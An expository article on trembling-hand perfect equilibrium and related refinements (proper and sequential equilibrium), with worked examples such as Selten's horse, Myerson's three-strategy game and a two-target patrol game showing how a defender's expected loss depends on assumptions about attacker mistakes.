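# Trembling-hand perfection and how a defender should model an opponent who may make mistakes

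## Games, equilibrium and the defender's problem

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's outcome depends on what the others choose. Economists use it to analyse markets and auctions, and since the 2000s security forces have used it to schedule patrols. A police force that cannot watch every terminal of an airport must decide where to send its officers, and the best choice depends on where an attacker will strike. The force must therefore decide whether to plan for the move that is best for the attacker, for a probability distribution over the attacker's moves, or for whichever move would do the most damage.

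Defenders usually plan for the attacker's best move, assuming a capable opponent will find it. But opponents make mistakes, and a plan designed for a flawless attacker can do badly against one who errs. The economist Reinhard Selten's 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, introduced trembling-hand perfection, which keeps only strategies that still make sense when every move has a small chance of being played by mistake. A defender who uses this idea must also decide which mistakes to expect.

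Researchers who design patrols disagree about this. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, describe two approaches. One puts a probability distribution on whatever the defender does not know about the attacker. The other fixes a set of possibilities and maximises the defender's result in the worst of them. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the worst-case approach for counter-terrorism, because there may be too little attack data to estimate a distribution.

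### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result, and a *payoff* is a number that measures how good a result is for a player. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while a pursuer waits at one of them. The fugitive's payoff is 1 for getting away and 0 for dying, and the pursuer's payoffs are the reverse. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one player can gain only at the other's expense.

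A *pure strategy* fixes every choice in advance, such as "cross at the first bridge". A *mixed strategy* assigns probabilities to pure strategies, as when the fugitive rolls a die to pick the bridge. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. If the pursuer always waits at the first bridge, crossing at either of the other two is a best response for the fugitive.

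No pair of pure strategies is stable here. If the fugitive's reasoning leads to one particular bridge, a pursuer who can follow the reasoning will be standing there, and the fugitive should then go elsewhere. But suppose that the bridges are equally safe and both players pick each one with probability 1/3. The fugitive now escapes two times in three, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. That makes the pair a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. If sᵢ is player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's, and uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, the condition is

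uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ′.

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one such equilibrium, so long as players may mix.

Equilibrium probabilities can look odd. Suppose that falling rocks kill one in ten people who use the second bridge and cobras kill one in five at the third. In equilibrium the pursuer waits at the three bridges with probabilities 49/121, 41/121 and 31/121. The fugitive crosses them with probabilities 36/121, 40/121 and 45/121, and so uses the cobra bridge most. This happens because each player's probabilities must make all three bridges equally good for the other. Given the pursuer's probabilities, the fugitive survives with probability 72/121, about 60%, at any bridge. A standard method is to find one player's probabilities by setting the other player's expected payoffs equal,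 and it also works for guards and targets.

Van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium* that a mixed strategy can also represent another player's beliefs about what someone will do. An attacker may have a firm plan, but the defender may still have to assign a 70% probability to one target and 30% to another. An *error model* is a rule that gives the probability of each move an opponent might make, including mistakes. On this reading, any such model has the same mathematical form as a mixed strategy, even though nobody is randomising on purpose.

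Van Damme sets out an argument for expecting rational players to play a Nash equilibrium. If a theory of rational play recommends a strategy to each player, the players should still be willing to follow it once they know the theory. This requires that no player could gain by deviating alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The argument is good for players who always act on their best reasoning, but it doesn't cover a player who intends to follow the recommendation and fails to do so.

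### Positions that nobody should reach

This problem becomes visible in games with several moves. Such a game can be drawn as a *game tree*, a branching diagram that starts at the first move and ends at the possible results. Farina (2024), in *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria*, uses a very small example called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a deck of 52 cards and leaves it face down. Player 1 can either quit, with no money changing hands, or offer Player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades.

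If Player 1 makes the offer, the game is in one of two positions, one with the ace on top and one without. Player 2 cannot see the card and so cannot tell which. A group of positions that a player cannot tell apart is called an *information set*, and Player 2 must choose the same guess, or the same mixture of guesses, at every position in it.

Player 1 can only lose money by making the offer, so in every Nash equilibrium Player 1 quits. Player 2's turn is then an *unreached position*, one that never arises if everyone follows the equilibrium. Since nothing Player 2 plans to do there affects anyone's payoff, every plan is a best response. In equilibrium, Player 2 can therefore plan to guess either that the card is the ace or that it is not.

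If Player 1 makes the offer by mistake, the sensible guess is worth about $981 on average and the silly one about $19, yet Nash equilibrium does not distinguish between them. Farina's explanation is that equilibrium strategies are optimised only against the strongest possible opponent, so they need not play well in parts of the game tree that only a mistake can reach. Selten's accidental moves address this case by giving Player 2's turn some chance of arising.

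A game-playing bot that assumes its opponent never makes mistakes can miss chances to profit from them. A defender who makes the same assumption has more at stake, because an attacker can hit a valuable target by mistake.

### Moving first, in public

Guards, unlike fugitives, do the same job every day, so an attacker can watch them before acting. Security researchers therefore usually model the defender as making a *commitment*, a mixed strategy that the defender fixes first and the attacker observes before choosing.

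The attacker knows the probabilities of the defender's possible choices but not which one the defender has made. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains this clearly for computer networks, where the defender draws a monitoring arrangement at random before each encounter. Randomising is worthwhile because the draw is secret. If attackers could see the arrangement before choosing a route, a random mixture would do no better for the defender than the best single arrangement.

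An early test case was Los Angeles airport, where a program called ARMOR went into use in 2007. It randomised the police checkpoints on roads leading to the terminals and the patrols of bomb-sniffing dogs. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a survey by researchers in the group that built it, ARMOR was as far as they know the first deployed use of game theory for operational security. The police kept it for ten years. Seizures of firearms and drugs rose after the program arrived, but its effect on safety is hard to judge because attacks are too rare to measure.

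Committing to a strategy in public often helps the leader, as a small game in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) illustrates. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two move at the same time, the leader should play Top, which pays 1 more than Bottom in either column. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. Suppose instead that the leader commits to Bottom with probability 0.51 and to Top with probability 0.49. Left is now worth 0.49 to the follower and Right is worth 0.51. The follower goes Right, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. (At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and the answer then depends on a rule for breaking ties.)

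The commitment model also requires less of the attacker. An attacker who has seen the probabilities can choose a best response without knowing the defender's payoffs, whereas in the simultaneous model the attacker has to know those payoffs and reason from them. Korzhyk and colleagues think this may be part of why deployed systems use the commitment model. They also accept that it does not always fit, because surveillance is costly, undercover officers are hard to spot, and some attackers will strike without looking first.

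### The structure of a security game

Korzhyk and colleagues define a *security game* as one in which an attacker picks a target from a list and a defender assigns limited resources to cover targets on the same list. Each target has four payoffs, because the defender and the attacker each get one payoff if the target is attacked while covered and another if it is attacked while uncovered. These payoffs can take any values as long as covering an attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

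What matters for each target is its coverage probability. A defender who covers targets 1 and 2 on half of all days and targets 2 and 3 on the rest has coverage probabilities of 1/2, 1 and 1/2. A player's expected payoff from an attack on target i is then

(coverage probability of i) × (payoff if covered) + (1 − coverage probability of i) × (payoff if uncovered).

The smallest interesting case has two targets, A and B, and one guard, who stands at A with probability c and at B with probability 1 − c. If the attacker meets the guard, the attacker gains nothing and the defender loses nothing.

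| Target attacked | Chance the guard is there | Attacker's gain if the guard is elsewhere | Defender's loss if the guard is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | c | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 − c | 1 | 4 |

Think of A as a famous building that would make headlines, and of B as a dull but vital substation. An attack on A succeeds when the guard is at B, which happens with probability 1 − c, so A is worth 2(1 − c) to the attacker. An attack on B succeeds when the guard is at A, with probability c, so B is worth 1 × c, or simply c. The two are equal when

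2(1 − c) = c, so 2 = 3c, so c = 2/3.

When the guard spends two thirds of the time at A, each target is worth 2/3 to the attacker. The attacker's only best response is A if the guard spends less time at A than that, and B if the guard spends more time at A.

The defender's expected loss is 1 − c from an attack on A and 4c from an attack on B. This game is not zero-sum, since the attacker values A more and the defender cares more about B. Korzhyk and colleagues report that the deployed applications are not zero-sum either. An attacker may consider a target's propaganda value or the cost of the attack, which may matter little to the defender.

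If c = 1/2, for example, A is worth 1 to the attacker and B is worth 1/2, so the attacker's best move is A. A defender who plans for that move expects to lose 1/2. If the defender thinks that one attacker in five will go to B by mistake, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. In the worst case for the defender, the attacker is certain to attack B, and the expected loss is 2. The patrol is the same in all three calculations, but the expected loss varies by a factor of four.

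In a game that is not zero-sum, an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender more than the attacker's best move would. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because the attacker's best response to any fixed defender strategy is by definition the worst one for the defender. In other games, it can happen even to a defender who knows how error-prone the attacker is and plans accordingly. In the model of *Beyond Best Response* (2026), such a defender does worst against a moderately confused attacker, rather than the flawless one that standard planning assumes.

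### Why an opponent departs from the prediction

If c stays at 1/2, the predicted attack is on A. An attack on B would then have at least three possible explanations, and how the defender should respond depends on which is correct.

The attacker may have made a *slip in execution*. They rightly decided to hit A but took the wrong road or pressed the wrong key. On the simplest view, the chance of a slip does not depend on the payoffs, so a slip that harms the attacker badly is as likely as one that barely matters.

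The attacker may instead have made an *error of judgement*, doing what they intended but having worked out the wrong answer. Perhaps they watched the guard for too few days and concluded that c was 0.7. A would then seem to be worth 0.6 and B 0.7, so they would choose B. Any estimate of c above 2/3 would make B look better. Such errors are probably more common when two options are close in value, and rare when one is far better.

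The third explanation is that the *defender is wrong about the attacker's payoffs* and the attacker has made no mistake. If this attacker values B at 3 instead of 1, then B is worth 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 against 1 for A, so attacking B is a best response and will remain one as long as the patrol stays the same. The attacker's point of indifference also changes, since 2(1 − c) = 3c gives c = 2/5 rather than the 2/3 the defender calculated.

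A single attack on B is consistent with all of these explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises analysts to suspect their own model when behaviour doesn't settle at the predicted equilibrium and the players no longer seem to be learning, because the model probably has the payoffs, the available strategies or the players' information wrong. *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, 1987) makes a similar point about the players' own assumptions. If players have even slight doubts about one another's payoffs, an unexpected move can greatly increase those doubts, because it can signal that the player who made it wants something different from what everyone had assumed.

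A defender does not always need to know why an attacker makes an unexpected move. One cautious method assumes that the attacker could choose any target whose value to them is within a fixed margin of the best target's. The method was designed for attackers who reason imperfectly, but Nguyen and colleagues note that its calculation is equivalent to a special case of the one used when the attacker's payoffs are uncertain. A defender who wants to assign probabilities to the attacker's moves does need to know the cause, because slips, misjudgements and unfamiliar goals make different moves likely.

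## Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium

In Guess-the-Ace, Player 2's silly guess doesn't affect the outcome, because Player 1 quits whatever Player 2 plans. In other games, a foolish plan at an unreached position acts as a threat and changes the outcome. Rasmusen (2005) gives a market example in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*. A monopolist earns 300, but a rival can enter the market at a cost of 10. The monopolist can then share the market, which earns each firm 50, or start a price war, which earns them nothing. Each cell gives the rival's payoff and then the monopolist's.

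| | Share | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 40, 50 | −10, 0 |
| Stay out | 0, 300 | 0, 300 |

In one Nash equilibrium the rival enters and the monopolist shares. In another the rival stays out because the monopolist plans to fight. That plan doesn't lower the monopolist's payoff while the rival stays out, so it is a best response. But once the rival has entered, the monopolist gets 50 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so a rival who can work this out has no reason to stay out.

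Selten proposed a first remedy in 1965. A *subgame* is a part of the game tree that starts at a single position, includes everything that can follow, and does not split any information set. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The monopolist's decision after entry is a subgame, and sharing is the only best response there, so the equilibrium with the threat is not subgame perfect. When players can see all earlier moves, an analyst can find subgame perfect equilibria by working backwards from the last decisions.

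A subgame cannot split an information set, because a player has to act the same way at every position in the set, so an analyst cannot solve one position as a separate game. Rasmusen points out that this often leaves the whole game as the only subgame. Subgame perfection then rules out no Nash equilibria.

### Selten's horse

Selten's 1975 paper illustrates the problem with a three-player game that economists now call Selten's horse, after the shape of its tree. Player 1 moves first and either calls on Player 3 or passes to Player 2, who either calls on Player 3 or ends the game. If called, Player 3 chooses Left or Right without knowing who made the call. The payoffs below are for Players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

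| | Player 3 plays Left | Player 3 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 calls | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Player 1 passes, Player 2 calls | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Player 1 passes, Player 2 ends the game | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In one equilibrium, Player 1 calls, Player 3 plays Right, and Player 2 plans to end the game if given a turn. We label this the *calling equilibrium*. Player 1 gets 3 and would get 1 by passing. Player 3 gets 2 and would get 0 from Left. Player 2 never moves, so any plan is a best response.

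The equilibrium holds only if Player 2 plans to end the game with probability at least 1/3, and that plan is its weak point. If Player 1 passed after all, and Player 3 was still going to play Right, Player 2 would get 4 by calling and 1 by ending the game, so Player 2 should call. But if Player 1 expected that, Player 1 would pass to get 4 instead of 3, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

Subgame perfection does not rule this out. The part of the tree that starts at Player 2's turn contains only one of Player 3's two positions, so it splits an information set and is not a subgame. The horse's only subgame is the whole game, so all its Nash equilibria are subgame perfect.

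In another equilibrium, the *passing equilibrium*, Player 1 passes, Player 2 ends the game and everyone gets 1. Player 3 never moves, but Player 3's plan still matters because calling would be worth more than 1 to Player 2 if Player 3 would play Right with a probability above 1/4.

Selten concluded that he had called his 1965 definition "perfect" too early. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* renames it "subgame perfect" and uses "perfect" for a stricter definition.

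### The perturbed game

The stricter definition gets rid of unreached positions altogether. Selten supposed that at every information set the player has a small probability ε of what van Damme reports as "momentary insanity". During such a lapse some unspecified psychological mechanism picks the move, and each available move c has a positive probability σ(c). A player who intends to choose c with probability s(c) will actually choose it with probability

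(1 − ε) × s(c) + ε × σ(c).

Suppose Player 2 in the horse game intends to end the game, has a lapse 1% of the time, and during a lapse is equally likely to end the game or call. Player 2 then ends the game with probability 99.5% and calls with probability 0.5%.

A game with lapses of this kind is a *perturbed game*. Every move has a minimum probability, ε × σ(c), so every position has a positive probability of being reached. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intentions are the best available, given that all players, including themselves, may lapse.

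As ε goes to zero, lapses become rarer and the perturbed games approach the original game. If a sequence of equilibria, one from each perturbed game, converges, the strategies it converges to are a *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* of the original game.

Weibull (2015), in *Lecture 4*, quotes Selten's description of rationality as "the limit of bounded rationality", reached by gradually removing the bounds. Selten was not trying to describe how people err, and the psychology can stay unspecified because the lapses vanish in the limit. He did assume that the chance of a lapse does not depend on what the player intended to do, and that lapses are independent, both between players and between one player's different turns. A player who has just done something absurd is therefore no more likely than before to do something absurd next. Of the three explanations for an unexpected attack in the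 patrol example, these lapses most resemble a slip in execution. An attacker who misjudges the odds, or who wants something the defender has not thought of, may well repeat the same unexpected move.

In the horse game, trembles rule out the calling equilibrium. Player 1 now sometimes passes by mistake, so Player 2 sometimes has a turn. Player 3 nearly always plays Right, so calling is worth almost 4 to Player 2, while ending the game is worth 1. Player 2 therefore intends to call. This is true however small the trembles are, so no sequence of them leads to the calling equilibrium.

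The passing equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, but Player 3's best plan depends on how likely each of the other players is to call by mistake. Let a be the probability that Player 1 calls by mistake and b the probability that Player 2 does. Player 3 earns 2 from Right if Player 1 made the call, and 1 from Left if Player 2 did. Before anyone moves, Right is worth 2a and Left is worth (1 − a)b, so Left is better if b is more than about twice a. Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024), in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, find the same threshold using a closely related definition that states the players' beliefs explicitly. Player 3 can plan Left for certain only if, once a call has been made, the chance that Player 1 made it is at most 1/3.

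So if Player 2 slips three times as often as Player 1, Player 3 should plan Left. If the two have the same minimum probability of calling, Right is better for Player 3 as long as Player 2 calls only by mistake. But if Player 3 always played Right, Player 2 would call on purpose. In the perturbed game's only equilibrium, Player 3 plays Right with probability 1/4, and Player 2 deliberately calls slightly more often than the minimum, which keeps Player 3 indifferent. As the trembles vanish, Player 2's deliberate calls vanish too, but Player 3's probability of playing Right stays at 1/4. Selten's definition therefore accepts any probability of Right from 0 to 1/4.

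### Do people play the horse this way?

The definition discards an equilibrium that gives the players 3, 2 and 2 in favour of one that gives everybody 1. In *Selten's Horse*, Sadanand and Tsakas (2023) think this goes too far. The usual reason for requiring sensible plans at unreached positions is to rule out empty threats, and they argue that Player 2's plan to end the game does not threaten anyone. The players also know that Player 2 does not call in any equilibrium, since Player 3 would not play Right if they expected Player 2 to call. But Player 2 is still tempted to call, because Player 3 cannot see who called, and Player 2 can take advantage of this if Player 3 expects the call to come from Player 1.

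Selten later helped test the game in the laboratory. In *Taming selten's horse with impulse response* (Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, 2025), participants chose how often to make each move over 100 automated plays, and repeated this for many rounds. When the computer regrouped 162 participants at random for 50 rounds, 37% of plays ended as in the calling equilibrium and 17% as in the passing equilibrium. In groups of three who stayed together for more than 100 rounds, the figures were 73% and 10%.

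These results count against trembling-hand perfection as a prediction of what people do. The fixed groups are weaker evidence, because people who meet repeatedly can reward and punish one another, which makes it a different game. In Selten's favour, many participants in the role of Player 2 gave in to the temptation he had pointed out. Player 2's most common choice, made in about 38% of decisions, was to call every time.

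### A shorter test, and why it always has a solution

Solving a whole sequence of perturbed games is tedious, and an equivalent test avoids it. Call a strategy *fully mixed* if it gives every move a positive probability. A set of strategies s is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of fully mixed strategies s¹, s², s³ and so on converges to it, and each player's strategy in s is a best response to every member of the sequence. For a game written as a table, the condition is

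uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢᵏ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢᵏ) for every player i, every alternative sᵢ′ and every k.

Nash equilibrium requires sᵢ to be a best response only to s₋ᵢ, the limit of the sequence. Trembling-hand perfection also requires sᵢ to be a best response to every term of the sequence.

An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy is the only best response to the others' strategies, because a small enough change in those strategies cannot make a different response better. A fully mixed equilibrium is also perfect, because every term of the sequence can be the equilibrium itself.

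Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided that players never forget what they knew or did earlier. The proof begins with a perturbed game with fixed minimum probabilities. The strategies that respect those minimums form a closed, bounded and convex set, so the perturbed game has an equilibrium by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The next step is to shrink the minimums towards zero and pick one equilibrium at each step. These equilibria all lie in the closed and bounded set of mixed strategies, so some subsequence converges, and its limit is by definition a perfect equilibrium.

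The limit is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so if a player could gain by deviating at the limit, the same player could also gain by deviating in perturbed games close to the original. This is impossible because the strategies in those games are equilibria.

### Weakly dominated strategies

A two-by-two game shows what trembles do when every turn is reached. Both players choose at the same time, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

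| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Bottom and Right form a Nash equilibrium. Against Right the row player gets 2 from either row, and against Bottom the column player gets 2 from either column, so neither can gain by switching. But suppose that the column player, aiming for Right, plays Left with a small probability ε. The row player's expected payoffs are

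Top: ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 2 = 2 − ε

Bottom: ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × 2 = 2 − 2ε.

Top is better by ε for any positive ε. The game is symmetric, so if the row player sometimes plays Top by mistake, the column player should choose Left. Any tremble therefore rules out the equilibrium in which each player gets 2. The only perfect equilibrium is Top and Left, in which each player gets 1.

Bottom fails because it is *weakly dominated*. One strategy weakly dominates another if it is never worse, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better. Top does as well as Bottom against Right and better against Left. When the other players' strategies are fully mixed, every case in which the dominated strategy does worse has positive probability, so it cannot be a best response. Therefore, no perfect equilibrium of a game in table form uses a weakly dominated strategy.

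Van Damme proved that the converse also holds for two players: a Nash equilibrium of a two-player table is perfect whenever neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. This makes perfection fairly easy to check. The test fails with three or more players. A strategy that isn't weakly dominated is a best response to some fully mixed pattern of play by the others, but that pattern may require their mistakes to be correlated, and Selten's trembles are independent. Miltersen (2008), in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can decide in every case whether a given equilibrium of a three-player game is perfect.

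Players can lose a lot by avoiding dominated strategies. In an example of Weibull's, two players get 9 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the one who chose B gets 9.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9 | 0, 9 |
| B | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose A, but B weakly dominates A, so the only perfect equilibrium is for both to choose B. If each player expects the other to choose B by mistake once in a million times, a player who switches from A to B gains one millionth of a point on average. The definition applies however small the gain is, but real players might reasonably ignore such a small gain and keep their 9 points.

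The possibility of trembles can also make a player avoid a risk that subgame perfection allows. In Rasmusen's Tremble Game, Smith can stay out for a guaranteed payoff or go in and let Jones choose Up or Down. If Smith goes in, Smith gets the same payoff as staying out when Jones plays Up, and less when Jones plays Down. Jones prefers Up, so going in is subgame perfect. But if Jones might play Down by mistake, Smith does better to stay out, so only the equilibrium in which Smith stays out is trembling-hand perfect.

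### Mistaken moves and mistaken plans

A game with several moves can be written as a tree, its *extensive form*, or as a table of complete plans, its *normal form*. The two forms can have different perfect equilibria because a player may tremble separately at every turn in the tree, but trembles only once in the table and ends up with a different plan for the whole game.

In an example from van Damme, Player 1 either stops, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or goes on. After going on, Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom while Player 2 simultaneously chooses Left or Right. The table below shows the payoffs from these choices when one of the payoffs is set to 2.

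| Player 1's plan | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Go on, then Top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Go on, then Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

In the tree, Player 1 should play Top after going on, because it is better than Bottom against either column. Player 2 should therefore play Left, and Player 1 should go on and collect 3. This is the only subgame perfect outcome.

In the table, Stop and Right are also a perfect equilibrium. Player 2's choice matters only if Player 1 fails to stop. If Player 1 is more likely to slip into "go on, then Bottom" than into "go on, then Top", Player 2's best response is Right, and Player 1 prefers to stop against Right. This cannot happen if Player 1 trembles separately at each turn, because reaching Bottom would then take two mistakes, which is much less likely than going on by mistake and then playing Top as intended.

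The tree can also allow an equilibrium that the table excludes. In another of van Damme's games, Player 1 in effect chooses whether to do a job personally or delegate it to Player 2. The job is worth 1 to Player 1 if whoever does it gets it right and 0 otherwise. In the table, the plan "do it personally and get it right" guarantees 1 and weakly dominates delegating. In the tree, Player 1 has to allow for future slips. If Player 1 expects to botch the job 5% of the time and expects Player 2 to botch it only 1% of the time, delegating is worth 0.99 and doing it personally is worth 0.95. Delegating is therefore perfect in the tree, even though it is weakly dominated. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that only the table version always excludes dominated strategies. In van Damme's own alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, players guard against other people's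 future mistakes but not their own.

Selten modeled trembles in the game tree. In his abstract, he calls the normal form inadequate for this purpose because it does not show which equilibria are subgame perfect. He instead proposed the *agent normal form*, a table in which a separate agent makes the decision at each information set and all of a player's agents share that player's payoffs. Trembles by these agents are the same as trembles at each turn in the tree. This model is more natural for an attacker who takes a wrong turn on the way to a target than for one who sets out with a bad plan and follows it faithfully.

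### Rare mistakes and common ones

Van Damme stresses that a perfect equilibrium needs to survive only *some* sequence of trembles, not all of them, and Weibull adds that the sequence need not be plausible. In the table above, Stop and Right depend on Player 1 being more likely to slip into the plan that ends with Bottom than the one that ends with Top, although the Bottom plan is worse for Player 1 whatever Player 2 does. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium excludes such cases by making worse mistakes much rarer. For a defender, a trembling-hand perfect strategy makes sense for some pattern of very rare mistakes, but it may be a pattern that no real attacker would show.

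Nor does the definition give an error rate. In the patrol example, the attacker intends to hit A as long as c, the guard's share of time there, is below 2/3. Suppose that the attacker hits B by mistake with probability ε, whatever the patrol. The defender's expected loss is then

(1 − ε)(1 − c) + ε × 4c = (1 − ε) − (1 − 5ε)c.

If ε is below 1/5, a higher c reduces the loss, and the guard should spend as close to two thirds of the time at A as possible without making B more attractive than A. If ε is above 1/5, a higher c increases the loss, and the guard should always stay at B.

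| Chance that the attacker hits B by mistake | Loss with c just below 2/3 | Loss with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.70 |

Trembles that shrink to zero always end up in the top row, where the defender should keep c close to 2/3. Against an attacker who errs 30% of the time, patrolling with c close to 2/3 loses almost 50% more than standing at B.

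## Which mistakes are assumed more likely

As trembles shrink to zero, their overall rate stops mattering, but their relative probabilities can still determine which equilibria remain. In the horse game, Player 3's plan depended on which of the other two players was more likely to call by mistake. The same difficulty arises when one player can make two different mistakes.

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, gave an example with three moves for each player.

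| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| Bottom | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: Top and Left, Middle and Centre, and Bottom and Right. Bottom and Right cannot be perfect, because Middle weakly dominates Bottom. Top and Left is perfect, because each strategy is the only best response to the other. Whether Middle and Centre survives depends on the trembles.

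Suppose that the column player aims for Centre, but plays Left by mistake with probability x and Right by mistake with probability y. The row player's expected payoffs are

Top: x − 9y

Middle: −7y

Bottom: −7 − 2x.

If the column player slips to Left with probability x and to Right with probability y, Middle is at least as good as Top when x is no more than 2y. Slips to Right must therefore be at least half as common as slips to Left. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, considers the case where both have probability ε. Top's expected payoff is then −8ε and Middle's is −7ε. Since Middle is better and the game is symmetric, (Middle, Centre) is a perfect equilibrium. But if slips to Left were three times as common as slips to Right, Top's expected payoff would be −6y and Middle's −7y, so the row player would switch to Top. Both comparisons hold however small the probabilities are.

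Nobody has a good reason to play Bottom or Right. Without those two moves, Top would weakly dominate Middle, and (Top, Left) would be the only perfect equilibrium. Adding them makes a second equilibrium perfect, but only because the definition allows slips to Right, which reduce the column player's payoff by about 7, to be as common as slips to Left, which reduce it hardly at all.

### Costlier mistakes are rarer

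Myerson's remedy was *proper equilibrium*, which ranks mistakes by their cost. Take a small number ε and a fully mixed set of strategies σ. These strategies are ε-proper if, for every player i and any two moves s and t,

if uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(t, σ₋ᵢ), then σᵢ(s) ≤ ε × σᵢ(t).

If ε is 0.01, a move with a lower payoff than another can be at most one hundredth as likely. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper strategies as ε goes to zero. Every finite game in table form has at least one, and every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

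In Myerson's game, when play is close to Middle and Centre, Right is a far worse mistake for the column player than Left. Properness therefore requires slips to Right to be at most ε times as common as slips to Left. Once ε is below one half, Top gives the row player a higher expected payoff than Middle. The row player must then rarely play Middle, which contradicts the assumption that play is close to Middle and Centre. That equilibrium is therefore not proper, and Top and Left is the only one that is.

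This rule can help a defender choose a strategy when perfection does not. Suppose that Player 1 hides a penny either heads up or tails up. Player 2 can guess which way up it is and win the penny if the guess is right, or can just grab it. Player 2 should grab it, and any mixture of heads and tails by Player 1 is part of a perfect equilibrium. But if Player 1 hides the penny heads up more than half the time, guessing tails is a worse mistake for Player 2 than guessing heads. Under the rule, if Player 2 guesses by mistake, the guess will almost always be heads, so Player 1 would do better to hide the penny tails up. In the only proper equilibrium, Player 1 is equally likely to choose heads or tails, which protects Player 1 in the unlikely event that Player 2 guesses.

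The usual justification for proper equilibrium is that people take more care to avoid mistakes that would hurt them more. This is plausible for errors of judgement, but slips in execution need not be rarer when their consequences are worse. For example, an attacker who takes the wrong motorway exit ends up wherever it leads, however bad that is for the attack.

The ranking is also extreme. Suppose that an attacker's best target is worth 1 and two others are worth 0.50 and 0.49. Properness makes mistaken attacks on the third target vanishingly rare compared with mistaken attacks on the second, although few attackers could tell the two apart. If both were worth exactly 0.50, the definition would not restrict their relative likelihood at all. (Quantal response avoids this jump by letting the chance of a mistake fall smoothly as its cost rises.)

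### Beliefs after an unexpected move

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson asked players to state what they would believe if an unexpected move occurred, instead of ranking mistakes. In an example from *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey by Hillas and Kohlberg, Player 1 chooses Stop, Up or Down. If Player 1 does not stop, Player 2 chooses Left or Right without knowing whether Player 1 chose Up or Down.

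| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Up | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose Player 1 is expected to stop but Player 2 gets a turn anyway. Let q be the probability that Player 2 then assigns to Down. Left is worth q to Player 2 and Right is worth 1 − q, so Left is a best response if q is at least one half. If Player 2 will play Left, Player 1 should stop.

A *sequential equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at every information set, meaning a probability for each position in it. At every information set, the player's strategy must be the best available from there on, given the player's beliefs and the others' strategies. The beliefs must also be *consistent*, which means that some sequence of fully mixed strategies converges to the equilibrium strategies and the probabilities calculated from that sequence converge to the beliefs.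 If Player 1 slips to Down twice as often as to Up, q is 2/3 throughout the sequence. Stop and Left is therefore a sequential equilibrium, even though Up is better for Player 1 than Down against either of Player 2's moves.

As with perfect equilibrium, the answer changes if Player 1 first decides whether to stop and only then chooses between Up and Down. Going Down now takes two mistakes, so Player 2 should believe that Player 1 went Up, and should play Right. Player 1 then does better by continuing, so stopping is no longer part of any sequential equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg regard the two versions as strategically identical, so they count this sensitivity as a defect.

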